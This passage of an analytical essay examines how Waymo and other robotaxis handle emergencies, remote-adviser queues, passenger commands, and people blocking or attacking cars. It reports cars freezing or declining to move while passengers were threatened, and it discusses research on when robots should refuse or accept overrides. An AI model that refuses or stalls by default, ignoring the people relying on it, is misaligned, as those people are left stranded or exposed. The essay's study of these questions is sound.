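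Waymo said that the car immediately began a U-turn to clear the way, according to CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*. If so, the car probably detected that it was in the way and attempted a sensible response. But a car stuck halfway through a U-turn blocks more of the street than one at the kerb. Waymo gave city and state officials a confidential account, so the public cannot tell why the car didn't finish the turn or what the remote employee tried.

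Robert Luckritz, chief of the local emergency medical service, said crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds. "We don't believe it had any impact on patient outcomes," he told reporters. He was well placed to judge and had no obvious reason to protect Waymo. However, the 57 seconds is how long the first crews took to arrive, not how long the car delayed the blocked ambulance. The same delay could have been much more serious if that ambulance had been the only one nearby.

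A second Waymo froze among the crowds near the shooting, as FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles* reported. For large incidents, the city emails operators and asks them to keep their cars at least 1,000 feet away for an hour or more. Waymo says it has since changed its rules to match or exceed this request. An email can keep more cars from arriving, but it cannot by itself move a car already in the street when the first ambulance comes.

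On 14 September 2026, two months after the federal letter about such obstructions, an empty Waymo got in the way of an Austin fire engine trying to turn into a hotel driveway with its lights flashing. A hotel guest, David Munoz, filmed what the car news site AutoSpies called a "slow-motion standoff". AutoSpies did not report how long it lasted, whether the car asked for help or whether the delay harmed anyone. The incident is therefore weak evidence about remote assistance, but it suggests that Waymo's changes after March had not ended the problem.

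### The San Francisco power cut

A much larger test came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left traffic lights dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. They also sometimes ask an adviser to confirm that it is safe to go.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion. The company had introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment and found them effective in smaller power cuts. As the outage continued, Waymo suspended the service, directed the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

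Waymo's Chinmay Jain later gave city supervisors a similar account, The Voice of San Francisco reported. He said the cars coped at first, but by evening their requests were overloading the remote staff.

Waymo's published account understates the disruption. It omits the 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, roughly one for every four or five dark signals that the cars crossed. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* describes this figure as a count of stoppages, though some reports treat it as a number of robotaxis. One car may have stopped several times. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

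Waymo counted 62 cars that its roadside crews or tow trucks had to retrieve, plus two that first responders moved, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). A Stanford CIS commentary points out that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Even if a remote adviser answers a car's question correctly, that car may be stuck until someone else moves the one in front.

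### When a thousand cars ask at once

Waymo had about 70 advisers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Suppose that each request takes an adviser two minutes. Together they can then answer 35 requests a minute. For *N* simultaneous requests, *c* advisers and *s* minutes per request, the time to clear the queue is

*T* = *Ns* / *c*.

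For 1,000 requests this is 1,000 × 2 / 70, or about 29 minutes, and the average car waits about half that long.

The figure of two minutes per request is an assumption. If each request took 15 seconds, which is closer to Waymo's description of ordinary exchanges, the same staff would clear 1,000 requests in less than four minutes. But the 70 advisers cover every city and include the specialists who deal with collisions and the police, so not all of them would be free. Questions about gridlock may also take longer than ordinary ones.

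Cars that get an answer may soon ask again. Suppose each car drives for ten minutes after an answer before it needs help again, and getting help takes at least two minutes. Each car then asks at most once every 12 minutes, so 70 advisers giving about 35 answers a minute can keep up with about 35 × 12 = 420 cars. With 800 cars, each gets an answer only once every 23 minutes or so (800/35) and spends about 13 of those minutes stopped. The service can therefore seem adequate until demand passes a limit, and then deteriorate quickly. This fits Jain's account of a system that coped in the early stages but not in the evening.

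On an ordinary day, cars request help for unrelated reasons, such as a parked van or a closed lane, so the number of requests is fairly predictable. A power cut causes hundreds of cars to request help for the same reason at the same time. According to SFCTA, the surge also slowed Waymo's answers on its telephone line for first responders, just when officials needed to report stranded cars.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

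An adviser can also answer quickly and be wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one case. On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to collect children, with red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires. It then asked an adviser, "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the adviser quickly gave the wrong answer.

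Four human drivers passed the bus before the adviser, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Nobody was hurt. Waymo had already begun a recall in December over earlier incidents with school buses, but this time the car waited correctly until the adviser gave it the wrong answer.

All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, argues that the school bus case casts doubt on this. The vehicles' check on advice probably works best when the suggested path would lead into something the sensors can detect. It is less useful when the adviser gives a false fact and the road ahead is clear. In the school bus case, the car had asked the remote adviser because it was unsure about the signals, so it had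 little basis for overruling her.

In the report, the senator also asks whether the adviser lacked an American driving licence or saw outdated images. The senator criticises Waymo for employing about half its advisers in the Philippines, but this adviser was in Michigan. Outdated images are also an unlikely explanation, because the stop arms were out when the car contacted her and still out when it passed the bus. Four other drivers may have misled her by behaving as if the bus had no active signals.

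A car can guard against such errors by requiring more evidence to resume than to stay stopped. Suppose that passing a bus with active signals is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly. The car should then go only if the probability of active signals is below 1/101, or about 1 per cent. If the probability starts at 50 per cent and the adviser is wrong one time in 20, her "No" lowers it only to 5 per cent, so the car should keep waiting. A second "No" from an independent adviser would lower it to about 0.3 per cent, low enough for the car to go. But two advisers looking at the same unclear image might make the same mistake, and second opinions would lengthen the queue in a power cut.

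One documented error does not establish how often advisers are wrong. No company told Markey's office how often its staff intervene, and Waymo declined to describe any crashes or near misses that its advisers had contributed to. Remote staff have also helped in some cases. After a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, an adviser in the same Michigan town phoned the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. Markey's office has announced that he plans to introduce a bill with reporting requirements and standards for advisers' location, qualifications and connection delays. The reporting requirements could be the most useful part, because the other standards are hard to set without knowing how often advisers make mistakes and why.

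### Four ways to reduce the harm

Doubling the number of advisers would only halve the time needed to clear the 1,000 requests, to 14 minutes. Clearing them in two minutes would take 1,000 people, most of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day. California's 30-second rule doesn't solve this because it covers calls from officials, not requests from cars. It would be cheaper to answer the most urgent requests first, so that a car blocking an ambulance doesn't wait behind hundreds that are blocking nobody. Waymo told supervisors that it had introduced a form of triage. Zoox takes cars out of service when its advisers are too busy, which limits demand but may leave some people without a ride.

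Reducing the number of requests has a larger effect. If cars handled 90 per cent of these cases without asking, the queue would fall from 1,000 to 100 and clear in about three minutes. Waymo has done this by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Since the cars could already apply the four-way-stop rule, many of their requests in December probably added little safety.

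The danger is that a car will fail to ask for help when it should. Police officers directed traffic by hand at some of San Francisco's dark junctions, and a car that confidently treated such a junction as a four-way stop would ignore them. First responders in Austin have reported several cases of driverless cars disregarding an officer who was directing traffic. A car that knows about a power cut should therefore be allowed to proceed without asking about the dead light, but not without asking about a person standing beneath it. Fewer requests would also do little to help cars stuck in traffic, as dozens of Waymos were after San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*.

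In principle, manual control lets a responder move a car without waiting for advice. San Francisco's fire department says remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car, so firefighters have to do it themselves. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its vehicles. Responders in San Antonio have training and a short guide on what to do when a vehicle stops responding, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

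The company can cause a delay even when the car can be driven manually. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) describes body-camera footage of a deputy constable who had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way after a fatal gas explosion. According to Witherite Law Group, a firm with a commercial interest in such cases, the remote employee asked for his name, badge number and agency before acting. His answers leave a record but are weak proof of identity, so an employee who can see fire engines behind the car should probably release it first and take the details afterwards.

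City officials object that manual control turns emergency crews into "default roadside assistance", and Waymo agreed at the San Francisco hearing that it relies on those crews too much. Manual control also requires a trained person at the car. It is best as a last resort for a car that is blocking an emergency response, with the operator's own crews responsible for all other cases.

Remote driving would let the company move such a car itself. Tesla told Markey that its staff may take direct control as a last resort once a car has slowed to 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. This is hard to reconcile with a Tesla executive's statement to senators in February that nobody could access the driving controls from outside the vehicle. Waymo has a more limited tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but says it has never used it outside training.

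The low speeds matter because a remote driver sees the road slightly late. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car moves about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 4 metres at 30 mph. Remote driving could therefore have helped with the car in Austin, which needed to move only a short distance. It would have been much less useful in the power cut, because an employee takes longer to drive a car out of gridlock than to answer a request from it, and the queue would have grown.

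## Requests from passengers

A robotaxi passenger can decide where the car goes but has almost no say in how it drives. According to Waymo's *In-car features*, a rider taps "Start ride" to set off, "Support" to speak to an employee, and "Pull over" to end the trip early. When a rider asks to pull over, the car looks for a safe place to stop, and an employee may call to check that everything is all right. Riders may also adjust the seats and windows, but "all other controls are off-limits".

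Waymo riders can change the destination or add stops during a trip. They can also call the emergency services through the app, which alerts Waymo's staff at the same time, according to Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses commercial passenger services in the state, describes some newer functions. Riders can move the drop-off point mid-trip, sound the horn, and tap an on-screen prompt to show that they need help urgently.

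In its rider rules, Waymo tells passengers to stay in the car during an emergency "unless there's an urgent need to exit" and forbids them to sit in the driver's seat or touch the steering wheel, pedals or gear selector. None of the listed controls lets a passenger steer, make a stopped car move or make the car break a traffic rule. Jalopnik calls nearly all the passenger's tools indirect, since the software or an employee still has to act on the request. Other operators may offer different controls.

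### What a fare does not prove

A booking shows that somebody has a working account and a means of payment, but not who is sitting in the car. In California, Waymo riders must be at least 18 to travel without an adult. Several parents told the San Francisco Chronicle that they ignore this rule, in an article republished as Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). One mother relies on Waymo for her children, aged 14 and 11. A couple put the app on their 15-year-old daughter's phone and connected it to her father's account, so software that relied on the account alone would identify her as her father.

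Waymo uses cabin cameras to look for children riding alone, which one article describes as "not an exact science". The company's lawyer acknowledged to a CPUC judge that parents send children alone, and said these parents risk suspension. *LA's Waymo Stunt-Riding Teens Get Account Suspended* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a witness in Santa Monica saw young people leaning out of the windows of a moving Waymo and thought one of them was eight or nine. Adults have also reported new age checks, according to *Waymo Is Trying to Crack Down on Solo Kids in Driverless Cars*, so the system probably stops some people who are entitled to ride.

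A complaint to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) alleged that Waymo knowingly carried unaccompanied minors and asked for its permit to be suspended until it complied with the law (Farrell, 2026, *Complaint filed against Waymo for illegally transporting minors*). When CPUC staff then asked for details, Waymo described an age requirement at sign-up, detection and intervention in the vehicle, and enforcement of its terms. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the updated safety plan in August, but that approval does not establish how often the cameras miss a child.

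In eight cities outside California, Waymo offers accounts for riders aged 13 to 17 that are linked to a parent's or guardian's account. If something goes wrong, staff can bring the adult into a three-way call. The linked accounts let the operator know roughly how old the account holder is and whom to consult, which is much better than guessing from a camera. However, the adult knows only what the teenager and the staff say about the scene.

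Judging whether a passenger is sober is also difficult. In July 2026 a Waymo employee told police in San Mateo, California, that two passengers looked drunk on the cabin camera and were firing what appeared to be a gun from the window. According to Ding's *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* (2026), police said the pair, both 15, had been drinking and shooting soft water beads. From the camera, the employee could tell that the passengers had probably been drinking, but not whether the gun was real. Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026) treats the case as part of a wider dispute about surveillance in driverless cars. Closer monitoring would make some passengers easier to verify, but it would also mean watching everyone else more closely.

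Duress may be the hardest condition to detect. A man who has forced his way into a taxi with the account holder can make her change the destination, and the request will look the same as any other. According to Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs*, the company does not record sound in the cabin unless a rider speaks with Support, so a spoken threat might not be recorded. A call from an employee could help, but if it comes over the cabin speakers, the attacker will hear both the question and the answer. A discreet signal in the app would be safer for a passenger who still has her phone.

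### Five conditions for obeying

Suppose that a passenger says she must get to a hospital and orders the taxi to make an illegal U-turn. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts a command. Applied to the U-turn, they are:

1. Knowledge: does the taxi know how to do it? It presumably has the software to plan a U-turn.
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do it? The road must be wide enough and the steering must work.
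3. Goal priority and timing: can it do it right now? It may have to wait for a gap in the traffic.
4. Social role and obligation: does its role oblige it to obey this person? She may choose the destination, but that does not necessarily entitle her to choose manoeuvres.
5. Normative permissibility: would it violate a principle? The turn is illegal, so it would if the taxi's principles include obeying traffic law.

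Briggs and Scheutz programmed the last two conditions into a robot as a logical rule. If α is the robot and φ is what the person wants done, the rule is

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ).

The robot adopts φ as a goal if it is obliged to do φ and nothing permits it to refuse. Its obligations depend on who is asking. A supervisor can request ordinary goals, but only an administrator can request certain reserved ones. A taxi could treat a new destination as an ordinary goal and a breach of traffic law as a reserved one, which only the operator could request. A passenger's request for the U-turn would then fail the fourth condition, however urgent the reason.

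For the fifth condition, the program contained only one principle, that the robot may refuse an action that could harm someone. An illegal U-turn on an empty road could pass that test, so a taxi would also need rules about what is legal. Taken literally, the test is also too strict for driving, because almost any movement of a car could hurt somebody. A taxi would need a limit on the probability of harm, like the collision limit it should apply to strangers' instructions.

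In a demonstration by Briggs and Scheutz, a small humanoid robot stood at the edge of a surface and refused an order to walk forward, because its sonar detected no support ahead. It agreed after the person promised to catch it. Briggs and Scheutz had allowed exceptions to the rule about edges, but they describe no check on whether the person was close enough to catch the robot or meant what he said. The lack of such checks would matter more in a self-driving taxi. The taxi can use its own sensor data to check a passenger's claim that the road is clear, but it has little way of checking her claim that her chest hurts.

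The demonstrations were proofs of concept, and Briggs and Scheutz planned more systematic tests. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) later argued that the wording of a refusal matters as well as the decision to refuse.

### Which refusals a passenger could override

Briggs and Scheutz concentrate on when a robot should refuse. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, a position paper with no experiments, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) ask what should happen if the person disagrees. The hospital U-turn is one of their examples. They propose that the machine check, in a fixed order, whether the request is feasible, safe, consistent with legal and ethical norms, and efficient. If the machine refuses, it must give reasons. The person can sometimes override the refusal, which starts another round of checks.

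The table gives their view of which refusals a user should be able to override.

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The machine cannot do it | No |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes |
| Unsafe for the environment, including other people | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| Unethical | Yes |
| Antisocial | Yes |
| Illegal | Yes |
| Inefficient | In an emergency |

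If a cyclist is approaching, the U-turn fails the safety check because it would endanger someone outside the vehicle. The passenger cannot override the refusal, even if she is having a heart attack. If the road is wide and empty, the turn is feasible and safe but illegal, so she can insist. The order of the checks matters because the passenger can insist on breaking the law only after the taxi has ruled out an obvious danger to others.

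The paper also describes a passenger without an emergency who wants the same U-turn to save time. He argues that the street is empty, with no police or cameras. The taxi refuses because the turn is still illegal. But the table lets users override legal refusals without requiring an emergency, so he could apparently insist too. Slavkovik and colleagues would have the machine and the user discuss such a refusal first, but they don't specify what would end the discussion. For driving, a better table entry for legal refusals would be "in an emergency".

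A taxi could often avoid a dispute with a passenger by asking what she is trying to achieve. Suppose she asks for an illegal U-turn because she wants to reach a hospital. She already has the authority to change the destination. If the next legal turning place is 400 metres ahead, using it adds 800 metres, or 72 seconds at 40 km/h. That delay could matter greatly in a cardiac arrest but hardly at all with a broken wrist. The taxi could set off immediately by the fastest legal route while an employee arranges for an ambulance to meet it.

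The requirement to give reasons can also conflict with safety. In San Mateo, the employee told the teenagers that the car was having issues and was disabled, according to KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026). Telling them the true reason might have led them to run or, if the gun had been real, to use it. But passengers who hear about the deception may not believe the next employee who reports a fault. Giving honest reasons is still a sensible default, and an operator should record the rare exceptions and defend them afterwards.

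### Can a passenger accept the liability?

Slavkovik and colleagues hold that to make a machine break a norm responsibly, a person must understand that the violation will occur and assume liability for it. They reason that people should be able to require such violations because machines are tools that extend people's will. A human driver can similarly decide to make an illegal turn and answer for it later.

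A passenger cannot easily take on the driver's legal responsibility under existing law. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo after an illegal U-turn and issued no citation because there was no driver, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo pulled over by San Bruno police for making illegal U-turn* (2025). California's newer notices of noncompliance go to the manufacturer. Neither practice treats the passenger as the driver. A passenger could promise to reimburse the operator, but that probably would not stop the regulator from counting the violation against the company or an injured cyclist from suing it. Legislators would have to change the law to transfer the liability itself.

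Even then, many passengers could not validly agree. American law generally lets minors cancel their contracts. If the 15-year-old using her father's account taps "I accept", the record may appear to show his consent, although he knows nothing about it. A drunk passenger may not understand what she is accepting, and a person acting under threat has not agreed freely. An unidentified guest might press the button and leave the account holder with the bill. The patient may be unconscious while a frightened friend gives the orders.

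An operator that allowed only identified, sober adults to override the vehicle would exclude some of the people who most need a driverless taxi. It might also refuse a child whose grandfather has collapsed beside her. The emergency is just as real when the passenger is a child, though her age is a good reason not to hold her liable.

Accepting liability also does not give passengers the right to put other people at risk. Slavkovik and colleagues themselves argue that users may not override refusals that protect nearby workers, who cannot consent to the danger. The same reasoning applies to much of traffic law, such as bans on U-turns, which largely protect other road users. Suppose a U-turn has a one in 100,000 chance of injuring someone the sensors missed. A taxi might reasonably classify that turn as safe, but if passengers across a fleet demanded 1,000 such turns a day, the turns would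 injure about one person every 100 days. The injured people would not have agreed to the risk or gained anything from it, even though each passenger had accepted liability for her own turn.

A passenger's willingness to pay the fine does not justify an illegal turn to reach a meeting sooner. When someone's life is in danger and the road is clear, the need to save that person justifies the turn, whoever pays the fine. The safety exception in California's certification rule might cover a hospital trip, although the rule does not mention one. Holding passengers liable would be more useful for deterring false claims of an emergency, with the operator reviewing each override afterwards.

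### A taxi that will not drive through smoke

Philip Koopman describes a harder case in *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle*. A wildfire has reached a town, and the only way out is through heavy smoke, but the vehicle's engineers have programmed it not to drive in such conditions. The occupant would rather take the risk than stay, and a human driver could make that choice.

Under Slavkovik and colleagues' table, whether the occupant can override the vehicle's refusal depends on how the vehicle classifies its reason for refusing, and all of the following reasons could apply on the same street. If smoke blocks the sensors so badly that the car cannot drive, the request is not feasible and there is nothing to override. If the main danger is to the occupant, she may override the refusal. She may also override it if the danger is damage to the car, because this is an emergency. But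 she may not override it if the car might hit people who are escaping on foot.

Waymo's stated operating conditions include "all rain, fog, and other conditions" except widespread snow or ice on the road. The company can tighten these limits at any time, and its cars are supposed to be able to make a fallback stop when conditions fall outside them. A passenger cannot tell from these statements how thick smoke would have to be before her taxi stopped.

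The strongest argument for an override is that stopping may be the most dangerous choice. Suppose that staying gives the occupant a 40 per cent chance of dying if the fire reaches the street, and that driving out gives her a 5 per cent chance whether it does or not. If *f* is the probability that the fire will arrive, driving is safer for her when

0.4*f* > 0.05,

that is, when *f* is above 12.5 per cent. If driving also carries a 5 per cent chance of killing someone on foot, and both lives count equally, *f* must be above 25 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the passenger does not have to be very reliable for her warning to matter. An eight-year-old who reports flames behind the car may be right often enough to justify leaving.

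The occupant may also have information that the car lacks, such as a neighbour's warning. Remote staff could assess it, but Koopman doubts that they can solve every safety problem, and he expects long waits when a disaster puts many passengers in distress at once. The phone network may also fail in a fire.

There are also good arguments against an override. A panicking passenger may send the car towards the fire, and a drunk one may see an emergency where there is none. Koopman also mentions misuse, such as stopping to block traffic or entering a bridge with no provision for pedestrians. One passenger cannot accept the danger on behalf of the others in the car. Requiring a qualified driver on board would solve part of this problem but would remove much of the benefit for people who cannot drive. And if the sensors cannot detect the road, a button that makes the software continue may cause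 a crash. The occupant would then need manual controls and the ability to use them.

An autonomous taxi should obey a request to stop more readily than a request to go. A passenger might have an attack of claustrophobia, need to escape another passenger or see smoke from the battery. Stopping somewhere safe does little harm, so the taxi should usually agree without assessing the passenger's age or sobriety. Opening the doors is a separate decision. Koopman thinks the vehicle should probably stop before opening them, and that an eight-year-old should not be able to get out in the middle of a highway to avoid school. He leaves open whether a passenger should be able to get out at a red light before the end of the trip, and how mature the passenger would have to be. Changing the destination might be a workaround, but he asks whether a passenger may do that if a parent chose the original one.

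In the wildfire case, an operator could rely less on the passenger by using official evacuation orders. Once an order covers the area, its cars there could run with lower safety margins, drive more slowly and let any occupant ask to leave. The order would need to be verified, but the operator can do that once for the whole fleet. If the fire moves faster than the authorities, some passengers would still have no order to rely on, and for them a limited override seems better than none. Koopman does not expect a perfect policy, but points out that failing to set a consistent one is also a policy choice.

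### What the tests of spoken commands leave out

Researchers have trained driving models to follow commands such as "pull over at the curb" and "follow behind the red car". Tandon and colleagues describe two datasets used in this work, Talk2Car and doScenes, which pair natural-language instructions with the vehicle's sensor recordings. Models trained on such data learn to find the object a command mentions or to plan a path that carries out the command.

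Neither task requires a model to judge whether it should obey. If a passenger says "stop beside that man" and the man is standing in the middle of a junction, a model that finds him has answered the first kind of question correctly. For planning, researchers commonly compare the model's path with the path that a human driver took. If the two positions at time *t* are *x̂*ₜ and *x*ₜ, the average error over *T* moments is

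(1/*T*) Σₜ ‖*x̂*ₜ − *x*ₜ‖.

A low score means the model drove much as the human did. When every command in a dataset is paired with a recorded drive that carried it out, refusing is never the right answer, so the dataset can't be used to test whether a model would refuse a dangerous order. The training scenes for *Vega* pair instructions with driving in the same way.

According to Tandon and colleagues, current systems "largely assume that user instructions are valid and unambiguous". They recommend that a vehicle estimate its confidence in its interpretation of a request and check whether even a simple one, such as "pull over here", is feasible, lawful and safe before planning a path. They also warn that researchers developed existing models in simulated or restricted settings, whereas passengers on real roads may give incomplete or conflicting commands.

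Derner's household-robot tests included unsafe instructions, so researchers can measure refusal. A driving version could use the same command in several scenes. If the command were "Make a U-turn here," the turn might be legal in one scene, illegal but on a clear road in another, and dangerous in a third because of a cyclist. Researchers could then add a claimed emergency and vary the speaker's apparent age. They would need to report both how often the model obeyed when it should have refused and how often it refused when it should have obeyed, because a taxi that rejected every U-turn would score perfectly on the first measure.

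## People who block or threaten the vehicle

One night in January 2026, a man crossed the street in front of a Waymo in San Francisco, then turned back and began screaming at it. Doug Fulop and two other passengers were inside. According to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*, the man punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot. He also tried to open the locked doors, so Fulop thought it unsafe to get out and run.

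The passengers called 911 and Waymo's support line. Waymo told them it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that they would be fine with the doors locked. After about six minutes, bystanders began cheering the man on. This distracted him, and he moved far enough away for the car to leave. The police arrived shortly after, and their report supported Fulop's account. A Waymo spokesperson called the attack very unfortunate but rare, and said support staff had stayed on the phone with the riders.

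The attacker never signalled to Fulop's car, but he made it stop by standing beside it, as an officer could by ordering it to. Stopping for almost anyone makes sense when a needless stop wastes a few seconds, but here it left three people within reach of a man threatening to kill them.

### The policy since January

Waymo's passenger safety plan, filed in California on 28 January 2026, covers "hostile individuals" outside the car. Riders can sound the horn and signal an urgent need for help. Waymo can also play messages through the car's outside speakers, including a warning to stop because the authorities are coming. The plan does not mention using the company's slow remote repositioning tool to get away from an attacker.

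In May, Waymo's cars still would not move with someone close by. On 9 May two men attacked a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson at a San Francisco junction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* reports that the car stayed still after one of them grabbed its bumper, and that remote staff declined Watson's request to move it while the men smashed its windows and climbed on it. Watson reported a possible cut from the glass. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) says the attack lasted about ten minutes and Watson could not sound the horn. Waymo's January plan presents the horn control as already in use, so either his car lacked it or he could not get it to work.

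Another rule in the plan could help an attacker. If the car detects that someone has tampered with its outside sensors, it stops, or stays stopped, until it is safe to proceed. A car should not drive with its sensors covered, but under this rule anyone could hold it in place by throwing a coat over them. The Star reports that in 2024 a man in San Francisco effectively disabled an occupied car by trying to cover its sensors.

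### Two riders who still preferred a driverless car

In September 2024 a man stepped in front of Amina Green's Waymo at a red light in San Francisco and asked for her phone number. According to The Autopian's *Creepy Video Shows Men Block Waymo Driverless Taxi To Harass Woman Inside*, he walked away briefly and returned with a second man. They stood in front of the car for a few minutes while she shouted at them to go.

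The car stayed still even after the men had left. It moved only when Green contacted support staff, who already seemed to know about the problem and offered to call the police. The men caused most of the delay, but the car or its operator caused the last part. Restarting sooner would have shortened the delay without putting anyone at risk.

Green later wrote that she had felt like a sitting duck, but she still thought Waymo was safer than ride-hailing services, whose drivers had watched videos at the wheel or made her uncomfortable. In a similar encounter in Los Angeles, five men on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo carrying Anders Sorman-Nilsson, an author. They banged on the windows and demanded that he open up, then gave up after about five minutes. He told reporters that he had felt safe because a human driver might have panicked, escalated the situation or made him hand over his wallet, and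 because the car's cameras were recording the men.

His argument is good as long as the windows hold. In autumn 2024, Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* found no reports of robotaxi passengers being violently assaulted or robbed. But Watson's attackers broke the glass, and Fulop believed his attacker would have too if he had kept hitting the same window. These incidents suggest that waiting usually ends without serious injury, but they are little evidence of what happens when an attacker gets in.

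### Why a car that always yields invites blocking

Suppose that stepping out in front of a car gains a pedestrian 1, because she saves a wait, and that being hit costs her 1,000. If *q* is the probability that the car hits her, stepping out is worth

(1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × 1,000 = 1 − 1,001*q*.

The value of stepping out is positive when *q* is below about 1 in 1,000. If one human driver in 500 is too distracted or drunk to stop, stepping out is worth about −1, so she should wait. If a driverless car would hit her only once in 100,000 times, stepping out is worth 0.99.

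*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses crossings as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way and both do badly if neither does. Millard-Ball argues that pedestrians will be able to behave with impunity because autonomous vehicles will avoid risks. This could make city streets much better for walking, but could also make the cars so slow in busy districts that fewer people want to use them.

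*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models the encounter as a game in which two road users approach a crossing point on a grid. On each turn, both choose whether to advance one square or two. Each receives a small penalty for delay and a large one if they arrive together and collide. Working backwards from the crossing point, the researchers find that if the two can signal their intentions only by their positions, the best strategy for each must include some chance of a collision. If the car removes that chance, the other road user can always go first by continuing to advance.

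No operator could adopt that strategy as it stands. Given the figures above, deterring a pedestrian requires hitting about one in every 1,000 people who step out. Even if only 1,000 people a day still stepped out in front of a large fleet, its cars would hit about one person a day.

In *Unfreezing Autonomous Vehicles with Game Theory, Proxemics, and Trust* (2022), Camara and Fox suggest using a milder penalty more often, such as moving into a person's personal space. If the pedestrian always gets to cross but suffers a penalty *d* with probability *r*, stepping out benefits her only when *rd* is below 1. A fright with a penalty of 2 would therefore deter her only if it happened more than half the time. The car would need to frighten people regularly, including some who had a good reason to be in the road.

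The researchers also tested their model with people. In a laboratory experiment, they had volunteers approach each other along a cross-shaped track and used their choices to estimate how they weighed delay against collision. Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021) then had people cross a virtual street in front of cars that the model controlled. These participants were more cautious than the laboratory volunteers, and most did not expect the car to stop in some scenarios. People may therefore not yet assume that a driverless car will always yield, though they could learn to from experience. No one could be hurt in either experiment, so the results are a poor guide to the risks people accept on a real road.

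These models also assume that the person wants to cross, but Green's harassers wanted the car to stay where it was. If such a man values blocking it at 50 and still values being hit at −1,000, he will block it unless the chance of being hit is above 50/1,050, or nearly 5 per cent. Measures that discourage impatient people may do little against malicious ones. Honking, for example, might deter a pedestrian in a hurry but encourage a prankster who wants a reaction.

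### How often people do it

Researchers noticed deliberate obstruction before robotaxis were common. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (Moore, Currano and colleagues, 2020) calls it "griefing", a word from online games for deliberately spoiling other people's play, and proposes design principles for dealing with it. *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2020) examines people's attitudes and intentions towards such behaviour. Stated intentions are weak evidence of conduct, since someone who would never admit to bullying a car may still do it with friends watching.

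More recent evidence comes mainly from news reports. The Washington Post's *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* (2024) reports interviews with four Waymo passengers, three of them women, who described harassment or threats from people outside the car. Laughing cyclists also held up one of the newspaper's reporters during a test ride in Golden Gate Park by weaving in front of the Waymo. Waymo described harassment and attempts to enter its cars during rides as "extremely rare".

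Serious threats can be extremely rare per trip and still affect many people. Waymo provided 15 million trips in 2025. If one trip in 100,000 involved a serious threat, there would be 150 a year, and someone who took 200 rides a year would have a 1 in 500 chance of experiencing one. This rate is invented, because the company's statements give no count. The true risk probably varies a lot with the hour and the street. Regulators could find the actual rate by requiring operators to report each case in which a person outside prevents an occupied car from leaving, and how long it lasts.

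### What the safety rules assume about other people

A car that prepared for every possible movement by everyone nearby could never leave the kerb. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposes limits on what a car has to prepare for. Its system, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), lets a vehicle assume that other road users behave within reasonable bounds, for example that the car in front will not brake harder than a stated maximum. If someone else exceeds those bounds and causes a crash, the vehicle that followed the rules is not to blame under RSS.

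The best-known RSS formula gives the minimum safe distance behind another vehicle:

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*.

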